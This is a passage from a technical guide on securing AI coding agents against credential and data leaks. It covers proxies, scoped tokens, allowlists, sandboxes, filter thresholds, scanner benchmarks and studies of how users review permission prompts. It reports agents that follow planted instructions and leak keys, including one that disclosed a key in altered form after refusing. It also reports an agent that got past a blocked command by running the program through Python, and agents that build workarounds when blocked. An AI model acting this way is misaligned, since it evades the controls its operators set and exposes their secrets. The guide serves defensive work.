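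For passwords with no set format, a plugin could keep a list of the real ones and search for exact matches. This works for unusual strings, but a password that is also a common word would set off constant false alarms. The plugin would also hold every password in one place, which is risky given that Li and colleagues showed that attackers can compromise guardrail plugins.

Confidential prose is even harder to detect. If an agent emails someone that the company will close its Leeds office in March, nothing in the sentence marks it as confidential, and the same sentence might be in a press release. Source code has the same problem, since a function from a private project looks like one from a public project.

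Data can also change form before it leaves. In a vendor's test described in ClawHub's *Guardrail Bridge Plugin*, an agent first refused to reveal an API key but later disclosed it in altered form.

The remedies below don't depend on recognising the data. They limit what the agent holds and where it can send things.

### One request through a credential proxy

A credential proxy is a program outside the agent's environment that adds the credential to outgoing requests, so the agent never has the credential. Docker includes one in its sandboxes for coding agents. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine, and the proxy runs outside it, on the host computer.

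Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a feature, still experimental, that fits the status server. The request goes through these steps:

1. Before starting the agent, the user stores the token on the host and links it to the domain `status.example.com` and the variable name `STATUS_TOKEN`.
2. Inside the sandbox, `STATUS_TOKEN` contains a random placeholder that begins with `sbx-cs-`.
3. The agent runs the `curl` command. The shell fills in the placeholder, and `curl` sends the request.
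4. The proxy checks that the network policy allows the destination and that the destination is one of the domains linked to this token.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
6. The server accepts the report, and its reply returns to the agent.

If a planted instruction changes the address, the check in step 4 fails and the attacker receives at most the placeholder. KeyClaw's gateway lacks this protection because it restores the real key before the tool runs. For well-known services such as GitHub, Docker's proxy simply overwrites the header that carries the credential, whatever the agent put there.

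Linking a token to a domain is useful because agents are bad at judging where credentials should go. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether agents give credentials to recipients who shouldn't have them, and every model it evaluated did. When explicitly asked to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 had a leakage rate of 31.2% and wrongly refused 6.6% of legitimate requests. Without an explicit request to log in, its leakage rate fell to 1.8%, but its false refusal rate rose to 88.3%. A proxy avoids this trade-off for the credentials it manages because it only has to compare domain names.

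The proxy is harder to set up for encrypted traffic, which it has to decrypt before it can insert a credential. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that this requires installing the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment. Some software, including the standard `fetch()` function in Node.js, also ignores proxy settings, so its requests may fail or go out without the credential. A custom tool can instead pass the agent's request to a service outside the sandbox, which makes the authenticated call. This needs no decryption, but someone has to write a tool for each service the agent uses.

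Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a proxy of this kind that their own company sells. From inside the sandbox, they searched for credentials in environment variables and common file locations, and sent requests to three public services that repeat whatever they receive. They found no credential, and all 16 of their checks had the expected result. The test was small and didn't cover redirects or an approved server that an attacker had taken over. An approved server could also repeat the token in an error message, so filtering tool results is still useful.

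One of their two connections failed because the proxy put the key in a header, but the provider expected it in the web address and rejected the request. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't do its job.

A real token can still get into the sandbox if the user sets a key there by hand or logs in to a service from inside it. Docker's `passthrough: true` setting also sends the real login token in, by design. The most common source is probably a forgotten file. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that an audit of a healthcare deployment found keys in shell settings, in configuration files that any user could read, and in `.env` files. A proxy protects these keys only after someone deletes the old copies and, preferably, replaces the keys.

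### Narrow and short-lived tokens

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent holding a key can both use it and reveal it. A proxy prevents the agent from revealing the key but not from using it. An agent following planted instructions could still use a token it has never seen to delete a repository or download private code.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their proxy, on a scale where 25 is the worst. The score for secrets pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for tokens with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These are the researchers' own estimates, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because a token that can delete files can still do so when a proxy holds it.

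The token therefore needs narrow permissions. The best token for the status server can only post reports. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing. A proxy can add limits that the provider doesn't offer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the cloud version of Claude Code handles Git, the system developers use to share code. The sandbox has only a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after making checks, such as whether the agent is sending code to the configured branch.

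An expiry time limits how long a stolen token is useful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends tokens that last for a single task, though these require more engineering and more frequent logins. Expiry helps most when a token ends up in a log or transcript that someone reads weeks later, and less against an automated attack, which may need only seconds.

These practices are not yet standard. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that agent software still handles secrets in an improvised way. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a standard in which hardware holds the agent's keys and each key works for only one service.

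### Restricting where data can go

Proxies and narrow tokens don't prevent the Leeds office leak, but a list of approved destinations does, because it blocks any request to an unlisted server, whatever the request contains. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, lets shell commands reach only approved domains and prompts the user when a command tries a new one.

A list of allowed domains gives less protection when its entries are broad. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) notes that allowing a domain in its own proxy opens the whole service, because the proxy checks where a connection goes but not what it carries. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing `github.com` can create a route for leaks, since anyone can have an account there. Claude Code's built-in proxy also relies on the hostname the program supplies, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach a server that isn't on the list.

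More precise rules need a proxy that decrypts traffic. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI models, describes one whose rules can specify the host, the path and the type of request. For the status server, such a rule would allow only `POST` requests to `/report`, so the agent could send its reports but not use any other part of the server.

Network restrictions only prevent leaks through the programs they cover. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, and leaves its other tools to the permission settings. Docker's sandbox contains the whole agent, but some external tool servers run outside it, on the host. An email tool on such a server can send a message to anyone, regardless of the list of permitted destinations. Even if the list covered the tool, it would have to allow the mail server, which can deliver to any address. If the agent needs to both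 read the business plan and send email, network rules can't stop it from emailing the plan to the wrong person, so the email tool needs its own list of allowed recipients.

### What a sandbox leaves readable

A sandbox limits which files and servers the agent can reach. Anthropic considers both limits necessary. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out any file it can read, and without file limits, it could alter the system to regain network access.

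Sandboxes often restrict writing much more than reading. By default, a shell command in Claude Code's sandbox can write only in the project folder but can read almost the entire computer, including files such as `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's tools store keys. To close this gap, the user can deny reading of the home folder and allow the project folder again:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
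    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."] }
  }
}
```

The project folder may contain secrets too. Docker's "clone mode" gives the agent a private copy of the project to work on, so it can't change the original. But Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the agent can still read every file in the original folder, including `.env` files that Git ignores. Moving secrets out of the project or putting them behind the proxy prevents this. Apache Magpie deals with inherited variables by starting the agent through a script that gives it a clean environment.

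Claude Code's sandbox also fails open by default. If it can't start, for instance because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` prevents this. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` stops the agent from asking the user for permission to run a failed command outside the sandbox.

How much isolation slows an agent down depends on the type. Anthropic describes the overhead of Claude Code's own sandbox as minimal. gVisor, which intercepts a program's requests to the operating system, hardly slows down pure calculation but can make work that opens and closes many files 10 to 200 times slower. Sandboxing also reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, though that figure doesn't measure how many leaks it prevented.

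### What the restrictions cost in finished work

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran six coding agents with individual protections on and off. They hid attacks in the materials for 23 coding tasks, such as a software package that contacts the attacker's server during installation. All six agents used the language model GLM-5.2 and attempted each task ten times per setting.

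Each task has one set of automatic checks for the requested work, such as whether the repaired code runs correctly, and another for the attack, such as whether a marked string reached the attacker. The percentages below are shares of checks passed, not of runs. The rows can't be compared because each protection had its own tasks and attacks.

| Setting | Work checks passed, off → on | Attack checks passed, off → on |
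|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| File path restriction | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| List of allowed commands | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one agent) | 85.0% → 83.1% | 26.7% → 23.3% |
| Automatic approval | 77.1% → 95.4% | 29.2% → 95.6% |

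Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks but also much of the work. Of the 162 work checks that the agents no longer passed, 161 required network access. In one run, Claude Code couldn't reach the package registry it needed, so it never downloaded the package that would have contacted the attacker. A list of allowed destinations that included the registry might have preserved most of the work while still blocking the attacker's server, so the 24.5-point loss is probably close to the worst case. That loss also comes from only two tasks, both of which needed the network.

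Forbidding certain commands improved the agent's work. In some runs without these restrictions, the agent followed a planted instruction and copied a signing key into its report, which made the report invalid. But command lists leave gaps. In one run, the agent's software blocked it from running a planted program from the command line, and the agent then ran the program through Python, which was on the allowed list.

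The effect of restricting file paths depended heavily on the product. It reduced Codex's attack checks from 100% to zero, but Claude Code's stayed at 97.5%. Anyone relying on such a setting should test it in their own agent.

Automatic approval differs from the other rows because switching it on removes a protection. With it off, a second language model reviewed the requests, so the result shows the value of that reviewer rather than a human one.

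Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how restrictions affected agents on 89 ordinary programming tasks that involved no attacks. Their strictest policy combined a list of 205 allowed domains, read-only system folders and the removal of administrator rights. Success rates for all 12 agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points under this policy, and their costs per task rose by 16% to 167%.

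The destination list was probably not the main cause. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost administrator rights, and then to 65.1% when the researchers added the other restrictions. The network limits alone made only one task impossible. But a list of 205 domains leaves an attacker many places to try, and the study didn't test whether the policy prevents leaks.

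The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. They retried or built workarounds, and those that hit the network limits hit them an average of 10.5 times per run. Their proxy returned only an error code. Avalon-M1's proxy also gives the reason for a refusal, which might reduce such retries.

An administrator can estimate in advance how much the policy will hinder agents. Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's standard solution under the policy. The agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%, on tasks where that solution still worked, but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% where it failed and another solution was possible. Running a team's usual build and test scripts inside the sandbox should therefore show which jobs the policy will disrupt. A log-only mode like the one in Avalon-M1's proxy can record the destinations those jobs need before the proxy starts blocking.

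## Measuring errors and setting how strict the filter is

Running a pattern filter in log-only mode can also measure its errors before it blocks anything. A stricter filter flags more calls, so it catches more leaks but also stops more harmless work. How strict it should be depends on how often it makes each kind of error and how much harm each kind does.

### Two filters, one day of calls

In a made-up example, a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 5 are real leaks. The company can choose between a strict Filter A, with 88% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and a lenient Filter B, with 50% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

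| Per day | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks caught | 5 × 88% = 4.4 | 5 × 50% = 2.5 |
| Leaks missed | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| False alarms | 9,995 × 2% ≈ 200 | 9,995 × 0.1% ≈ 10 |
| Precision | 4.4 / 204.3 ≈ 2.2% | 2.5 / 12.5 ≈ 20% |

Filter A misses less than one leak a day on average, but only one in 46 of its alarms is real. A larger share of Filter B's alarms are real, one in five, but it misses half the leaks.

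Accuracy, the share of all calls that a filter judges correctly, does not help in choosing between Filter A (98.0%) and Filter B (99.88%). A filter that never flags anything would be 99.95% accurate, because only 0.05% of calls are leaks.

### What each error costs

Let C_fp be the cost of blocking a harmless call, C_fn the cost of letting a leak through, and p the probability that a flagged call is a leak. Blocking the call is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Letting the call through has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

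`(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn`

Adding p × C_fp to both sides and dividing by C_fp + C_fn gives the rule:

`p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)`

The threshold comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). This form of it assumes that correct decisions cost nothing.

Suppose a false block costs $2 for a minute or two of someone's time, and a leak costs $5,000 because someone has to replace the key and find out whether anyone used it. The threshold is then 2/5,002, or about 0.04%, so blocking saves money if more than about one in 2,500 flagged calls is a leak. Even Filter A's precision of 2.2% is far above that.

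To choose between the filters, the company should look at the extra alarms. If Filter A flags everything that Filter B does, its other 192 alarms contain 1.9 leaks. That is about 1%, or 25 times the threshold, so the extra alarms are worth having. The daily totals lead to the same choice:

| Per day | No filter | Filter B | Filter A | Block every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaks | $25,000 | $12,500 | $3,000 | $0 |
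| Cost of false blocks | $0 | $20 | $400 | $19,990 |
| Total | $25,000 | $12,520 | $3,400 | $19,990 |

Filter A catches 1.9 more leaks than Filter B but blocks 190 more harmless calls, so it is cheaper if a leak costs more than about 100 times as much as a false block. If a leak costs $5,000, Filter B becomes cheaper when a false block costs more than $50, for instance because it stops an overnight job.

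Charging $2 for every false block, however many there are, is a mistake, because it makes blocking every call look cheaper than having no filter. A user who meets one false block loses a minute, but one who meets dozens may remove the filter. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) repeats a warning by Chess and McGraw that too many false positives can lead to 100% false negatives, because people stop using the tool. The company should therefore also limit the number of false blocks per person. Filter A's 200 a day amount to 2 each for 100 users, but 40 each for 5.

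The rule also assumes that a block prevents the leak. If the agent gets the secret out another way half the time, blocking does half as much good and the threshold roughly doubles, to 0.08%. Having a person review the alarms changes the calculation again, because reviewers may approve nearly everything. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

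Personal data often needs a different threshold. If a leaked email address costs $1 and a false block still costs $2, blocking saves money only when more than two-thirds of the alarms are real leaks. ClawGuardian's default of warning about email addresses rather than blocking them is reasonable on those figures.

The hard part is estimating p. scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, includes an example whose comments say that the threshold holds if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. Calibrated means that among calls to which the model gives a 10% probability, about 10% really are leaks. (The example has costs of 1 and 5 and gives the threshold as 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6. With costs as unequal as $2 and $5,000, this slip would hardly matter.)

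Pattern filters don't produce probabilities. An entropy of 3.5 bits doesn't by itself show how likely a string is to be a key. The company can instead measure each rule's precision on its own calls, but this takes a lot of data when leaks are rare. If a rule has raised 300 alarms and none was real, its true precision could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 0.04% would take about 7,500 false alarms in a row. A short trial therefore can't prove that a noisy rule isn't worth keeping, so the company also has to consider what the rule matches. A rule that mostly flags nine-digit order numbers needs a narrower pattern, regardless of the cost formula's result.

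### The SecretBench comparison

Published comparisons of secret scanners give a rough idea of the error rates to expect, although most test the scanners on source code rather than tool calls. In 2023, Basak, Cox and colleagues ran nine scanners on SecretBench, a labelled collection of secrets from 818 public GitHub repositories.

Basak, Neil and colleagues built the *SecretBench* collection by searching GitHub with 761 regular expressions, picking repositories that covered many kinds of secret, and running TruffleHog and Gitleaks on them. Two of the researchers then independently inspected all 97,479 candidates and labelled 15,084 as true secrets. The team also asked 200 developers about secrets they had committed. Of the 56 who replied, 44 fully agreed with the label, 6 disagreed and 6 were unsure.

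Only 4,457 of the 15,084 secrets are distinct, and the rest are copies, so the comparison measures recall in two ways. The strict measure requires a scanner to find every copy, in the right version, file and line. The loose measure requires it to find each distinct secret at least once in the repository.

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall, every copy | Recall, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
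| GitHub Secret Scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 3% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 86% | 88% |
| Commercial X (anonymous) | 86,607 | 25% | 22% | 48% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 23% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 31% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 1% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | | 67% |

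Two scanners' output lacked the detail needed for the strict count. The precision figures for Whispers and SpectralOps are calculated from the published counts because the paper rounds both to 1%.

The paper's text gives GitHub's recall as 6%, which fits neither column. The 36% is doubtful too, because GitHub raised only 1,292 correct alerts, fewer than the 1,606 different secrets it supposedly found. The excess is probably due to the matching method, which accepted roughly similar strings, so one reported private key could match several in the collection. For a guardrail plugin, the strict count is the closer comparison, because a single unflagged copy of a key is enough for a leak. But a scanner that reports each secret only once does badly on that count even if it recognises every key.

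SecretBench was built in a way that favours Gitleaks and TruffleHog, as Basak, Cox and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out secrets that both scanners missed, which inflates their measured recall. If another scanner finds one of these secrets, the comparison counts it as a false positive, which lowers that scanner's measured precision.

Recall varied greatly by type of secret. On the loose count, TruffleHog found 98% of database and server addresses but only 17% of passwords, while Gitleaks found 41% of the addresses and 85% of the passwords. Basak, Cox and colleagues recommend choosing a scanner for the kinds of secret a project contains. Running both scanners would cover more types but also produce both sets of false alarms.

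The researchers examined 50 false positives from each scanner and found that many came from loose patterns. One password pattern matched `pwd`, a Unix command that prints the current folder. This is a nuisance when scanning a repository, but a filter on an agent's shell would block a very common command. TruffleHog flagged `add-a-file-using-the-`, part of the address of a GitLab help page, because it was the length of a GitLab token and appeared near the word "gitlab". Other patterns matched the header of a private key with no key after it, and entropy tests flagged the random-looking identifiers that Git gives to each saved version.

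Missed secrets had equally simple causes. Whispers looked for "key" or "token" only at the end of the text, so it missed some secrets where the word came first. GitGuardian's ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most real secrets. TruffleHog had no rules for some providers, and nobody had updated the rules for Whispers since August 2021.

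Turning on live checks raised TruffleHog's precision from 6% to 90% but cut its output from about 91,000 alerts to 611. The number of correct alerts fell by nine-tenths, from 5,426 to about 550. Many of the lost alerts were probably for expired keys, which a plugin doesn't need to catch. However, TruffleHog also drops working keys if it can't reach the provider, and missing those is a serious failure for a plugin.

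All nine scanners have changed since 2023, so the table is mainly of historical interest. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) got much better results on the same collection by having a language model judge each candidate along with 200 characters of surrounding code. They trained a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on 24,000 labelled candidates and tested it on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. It missed 37 secrets and raised 4 false alarms.

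The precision of 99.7% applies only to a test set in which half the strings are secrets, but the error rates allow a rough estimate for other mixtures. If the model did equally well on Filter A's alarms, it would still flag 4.3 of the 4.4 leaks and cut false alarms from 200 a day to about one every two days. It would probably do worse in practice. Rahman and colleagues split the data at random, and most of SecretBench's true secrets are copies, so many of the test secrets were probably also in the training data. The model also classified only strings that regular expressions had already picked out, so it can't catch secrets that those expressions miss.

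### Secrets in production web applications

Recall was much lower in a test on different material. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026), nine scanners searched the JavaScript that one organisation's web applications send to visitors' browsers. Claude Opus 4.7 and a human analyst had identified 194 credentials in that code. The table shows the five scanners that found the most.

| Scanner | Credentials found | Recall | False positives | Precision |
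|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 77.8% | 24 | 86.3% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 36.6% | 8 | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 32.5% | 1,402 | 4.3% |
| JSluice | 62 | 32.0% | 89 | 41.1% |
| Titus | 40 | 20.6% | 11 | 78.4% |

TruffleHog missed most of these credentials because it didn't recognise their types. It found 71 of the 96 credentials in four categories and none of the 98 in the other four. The largest group it missed was 54 keys for Microsoft's Azure API Management service, each made up of 32 hexadecimal digits with no prefix.

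SecretSifter had an advantage because Gorijala wrote it. In a follow-up paper from November 2026, Gorijala acknowledges already knowing this organisation's credential types when developing several of the tool's rules. Also, in the breakdown by type, SecretSifter finds 189 of the 194 credentials, which is hard to reconcile with the total of 151.

Gorijala wrote six rules for the organisation's most common types of credential and added them to the scanners that accept custom rules. On a subset of 129 credentials, TruffleHog's recall rose from 7.0% to 49.6%. According to the follow-up, the best of these scanners were then statistically indistinguishable from SecretSifter on unencrypted text. A company can probably gain more by writing a few rules for its own keys than by switching scanners. It is unclear whether the table's figures for TruffleHog include the added rules, because the earlier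 paper says they do, but the follow-up presents the same figures as default results.

The nine scanners together missed 43 of the 194 credentials, or 22%. Gorijala reports that they missed 27, but that figure leaves out 16 that only Claude found.

### Uber's hook and detector

Uber has published results from daily use on its employees' computers. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads agent sessions after the fact and a hook that blocks secrets in prompts.

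Uber built the detector first. Once an hour, a program on each machine collects the records that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep, and reconstructs what the user asked, how the agent reasoned and which tools it called. A language model screens each session and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which can look up a tool's source code, known attack techniques and company policy before it decides. The system has run for more than ten months and covers over 7,200 machines and 10,000 sessions a day.

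The detector found hundreds of credentials that employees had accidentally shared outside the company, often too late to prevent the exposure. Uber therefore added the hook to Cursor and Claude Code. The hook scans each prompt with regular expressions and entropy thresholds before the agent sends it to the model. Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials and 6 were false positives.

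The hook's precision is therefore 97.2%, which is high for a pattern filter. Its recall is unknown, because Li, Hu and colleagues don't report how many credentials it missed. It wrongly flagged only six strings in at least 200,000 sessions, and a filter that flags so little harmless text may also miss many credentials. The count includes each string only once, so a harmless string that blocked 50 prompts would count as one error. The hook scans prompts, so its precision may not hold for tool calls, which contain more file hashes, identifiers and other random-looking text.

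Li, Hu and colleagues tested the detector on a benchmark they built of 302 tasks, 42 of which contained attacks. The attacks included data theft, planted instructions, malicious tools and abuse of permissions. The detector caught 28 of the 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three competing systems each caught 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms.

With zero false positives in 260, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.1% (95% confidence), which would mean more than 100 false alarms a day at 10,000 sessions a day. In daily use, Uber's analysts labelled 49% of the detector's alerts as false positives. Another 34% were real problems, mostly exposed credentials, and 17% were real but not malicious, such as tests by Uber's own security staff. Many of the false alarms came from long sessions in which the agent analysed large amounts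 of code.

The benchmark also comes from the same company as the detector. On AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests, the detector caught all 38 attacks and raised 3 false alarms on 55 harmless tasks. Meta's LlamaFirewall caught 37 of those attacks but only 8 of the 42 in Uber's benchmark. Results for secret scanners depend just as much on the test material. In Mishra's study, the scanners' ranking by false alarms on made-up samples was reversed on real code.

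Li, Hu and colleagues also tried a stricter setting that sent every session straight to the second model. Recall rose from 67% to about 80%, with 2 false alarms among the 260 harmless tasks. The average cost per task rose from $0.024 to $0.031, which would add only about $70 a day for 10,000 sessions. The false alarms would be the greater burden, because at that volume there would be about 77 a day and an analyst would have to review each one. Uber kept the first model for this reason, but Li, Hu and colleagues write that there is "no single universal operating point".

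### Measuring a filter on logged calls

A company can measure its own filter by replaying logged tool calls through it without running or blocking them. A week of ordinary work is a reasonable start, and would raise about 1,400 alarms with Filter A and about 90 with Filter B. The log has to contain the original arguments, because redaction removes the secrets that the filter should find. The log therefore needs protection too. Uber encrypts its session records and lets only security staff read them.

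Someone then labels each alarm, or a random sample from each rule, as a leak or a harmless call. It helps to write down the criteria first. They should cover the call's destination, since an internal token is harmless when sent to the company's status server but not when emailed to a stranger. They should also cover strings that may not count as secrets. Some of the 37 secrets that Rahman and colleagues' model missed were test keys beginning with `pk_test_`, which SecretBench counts as secrets but the model classified as public.

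Two people should label part of the sample separately to see how often they disagree. Even published labels contain mistakes. OpenAI, for example, tested Privacy Filter on both the original CredData labels and a corrected version.

The labelled alarms give the filter's precision and a good estimate of its false-positive rate, but not its recall, because missed leaks raise no alarm. Reading unflagged calls is a slow way to find missed leaks. Filter A misses 0.6 leaks among roughly 9,800 unflagged calls a day, so a reviewer would have to read about 16,000 calls, on average, to find one.

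Planting fake secrets is faster. The tester copies harmless calls from the log, puts a fake secret in each copy and runs the copies through the filter. A few precautions keep the result honest:

- The fakes should follow the formats that providers and the company itself use, not the filter's own patterns. Otherwise the test leaves out every kind of secret for which the filter has no rule.
- They should appear wherever real secrets might, including headers, web addresses and the text of emails. Many should appear alone, because a tool call often contains only one key.
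- Fake GitHub tokens need a valid checksum, or a filter that tests it will rightly ignore them. The tester also has to turn off live checks, which reject every fake.
- Encoded or split secrets belong in a separate count, since they test resistance to an attacker rather than to carelessness.

If the filter catches 88 of 100 fakes, its true recall on calls like these is probably between 80% and 93%. To estimate recall across all types of sensitive data, the tester should weight each type's recall by how often the company's agents handle that type.

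The next step is to count the errors for each tool separately. The invented figures below divide Filter A's 200 daily false alarms among four tools and add a test with 100 fakes per tool.

| Tool | Calls a day | False alarms a day | False-positive rate | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 6,000 | 40 | 0.7% | 85 |
| File writing | 2,500 | 150 | 6.0% | 95 |
| Web requests | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 60 |
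| Email | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 96 |

Three-quarters of the false alarms come from writing files, where a match usually does the least harm because the text stays on the machine. Changing that tool's action from "block" to "warn" would reduce false blocks from 200 a day to 50, though the filter should still block writes to any folder that the agent publishes or shares. The email filter can start blocking immediately. The web request filter misses 40% of the fakes, and web requests send data out, so its patterns need fixing before anyone relies on them. They may fail when an `&` follows the key.

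After changing a rule or threshold, the tester replays the log and counts the errors again. The tester should adjust the filter on one week's calls and check it on another week's, because settings tuned to one set of calls will look better on that set than on new ones.

A replay can't show how an agent would react to a block, because the agent in the logs was never blocked. It might have found a safe alternative, retried repeatedly or abandoned the task. To measure the work lost to blocking, the company can turn blocking on for a small group of users, starting with the most precise rules, and compare how many tasks their agents finish with the filter on and off.

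## Asking the user to confirm

In the cost calculation, the filter either blocks a flagged call or lets it through. A confirmation prompt leaves that choice to the user, who often has information that the filter lacks, such as whether a recipient is a colleague. (ClawGuardian's "agent-confirm" asks the agent instead, so it doesn't have this advantage.) But a prompt prevents a leak only if the user reads it and refuses, and users of coding agents seldom refuse.

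### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review Claude Code's permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

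Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode classifier, a language model that reviews tool calls in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

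The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. Testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed (6 of 116, or 5.2%) than those it blocked (14.6%).

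When a guardrail plugin asks for confirmation, the user can overrule it, so a dangerous command is stopped only if the detector flags it and the user refuses it. Both happened for 137 of the 1,053 commands (13.0%). If the testers could overrule it, a detector that catches 89% of dangerous commands would stop no more of them than the testers did unaided. However, the testers had no sign that a detector had flagged anything, and a specific warning might have made them more careful.

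### Prompts in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They evidently look at some of what the agent shows them, although rejecting a plan is probably also a common way to ask for changes. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%.

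Many users have also written rules to reduce the number of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, with rules like `Bash(python:*)`. Either kind of rule lets the agent run almost anything, since a Python script can read a file and send it anywhere. About a quarter or about half of users have such a rule, depending on whether the percentages refer to only those with rules or to all users, which isn't clear.

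Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. A plugin that asks for confirmation is therefore often asking people who have chosen not to be interrupted. Allow rules are less of a problem for a plugin that blocks calls, because Claude Code runs the plugin's hook before its own permission checks.

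*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions had run with automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effects clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

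Developers' own accounts are more flattering, though many admit to approving without much care. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast assistant.

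*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. 21% did so when the agent wanted to read secrets or other sensitive files, and 36% when it wanted to use the internet or connected tools. Being careful with code doesn't seem to carry over to approval prompts. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, and that difference could be due to chance.

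Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents weren't more careful about approvals either. Of these developers, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. The survey can't show what causes the gap, but a company shouldn't expect developers to review confirmation prompts more carefully just because they've been told about leaked keys.

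### How far the experiment applies

Anthropic published its experiment to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. In an earlier, more cautious post, it conceded that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

The testers also had little to lose, because neither the code nor the machine was theirs. People may take more care with their own files and their employer's keys. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive than usual. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the dangerous commands would have leaked data and how many would have destroyed it, so the refusal rate for leaks alone could be higher or lower.

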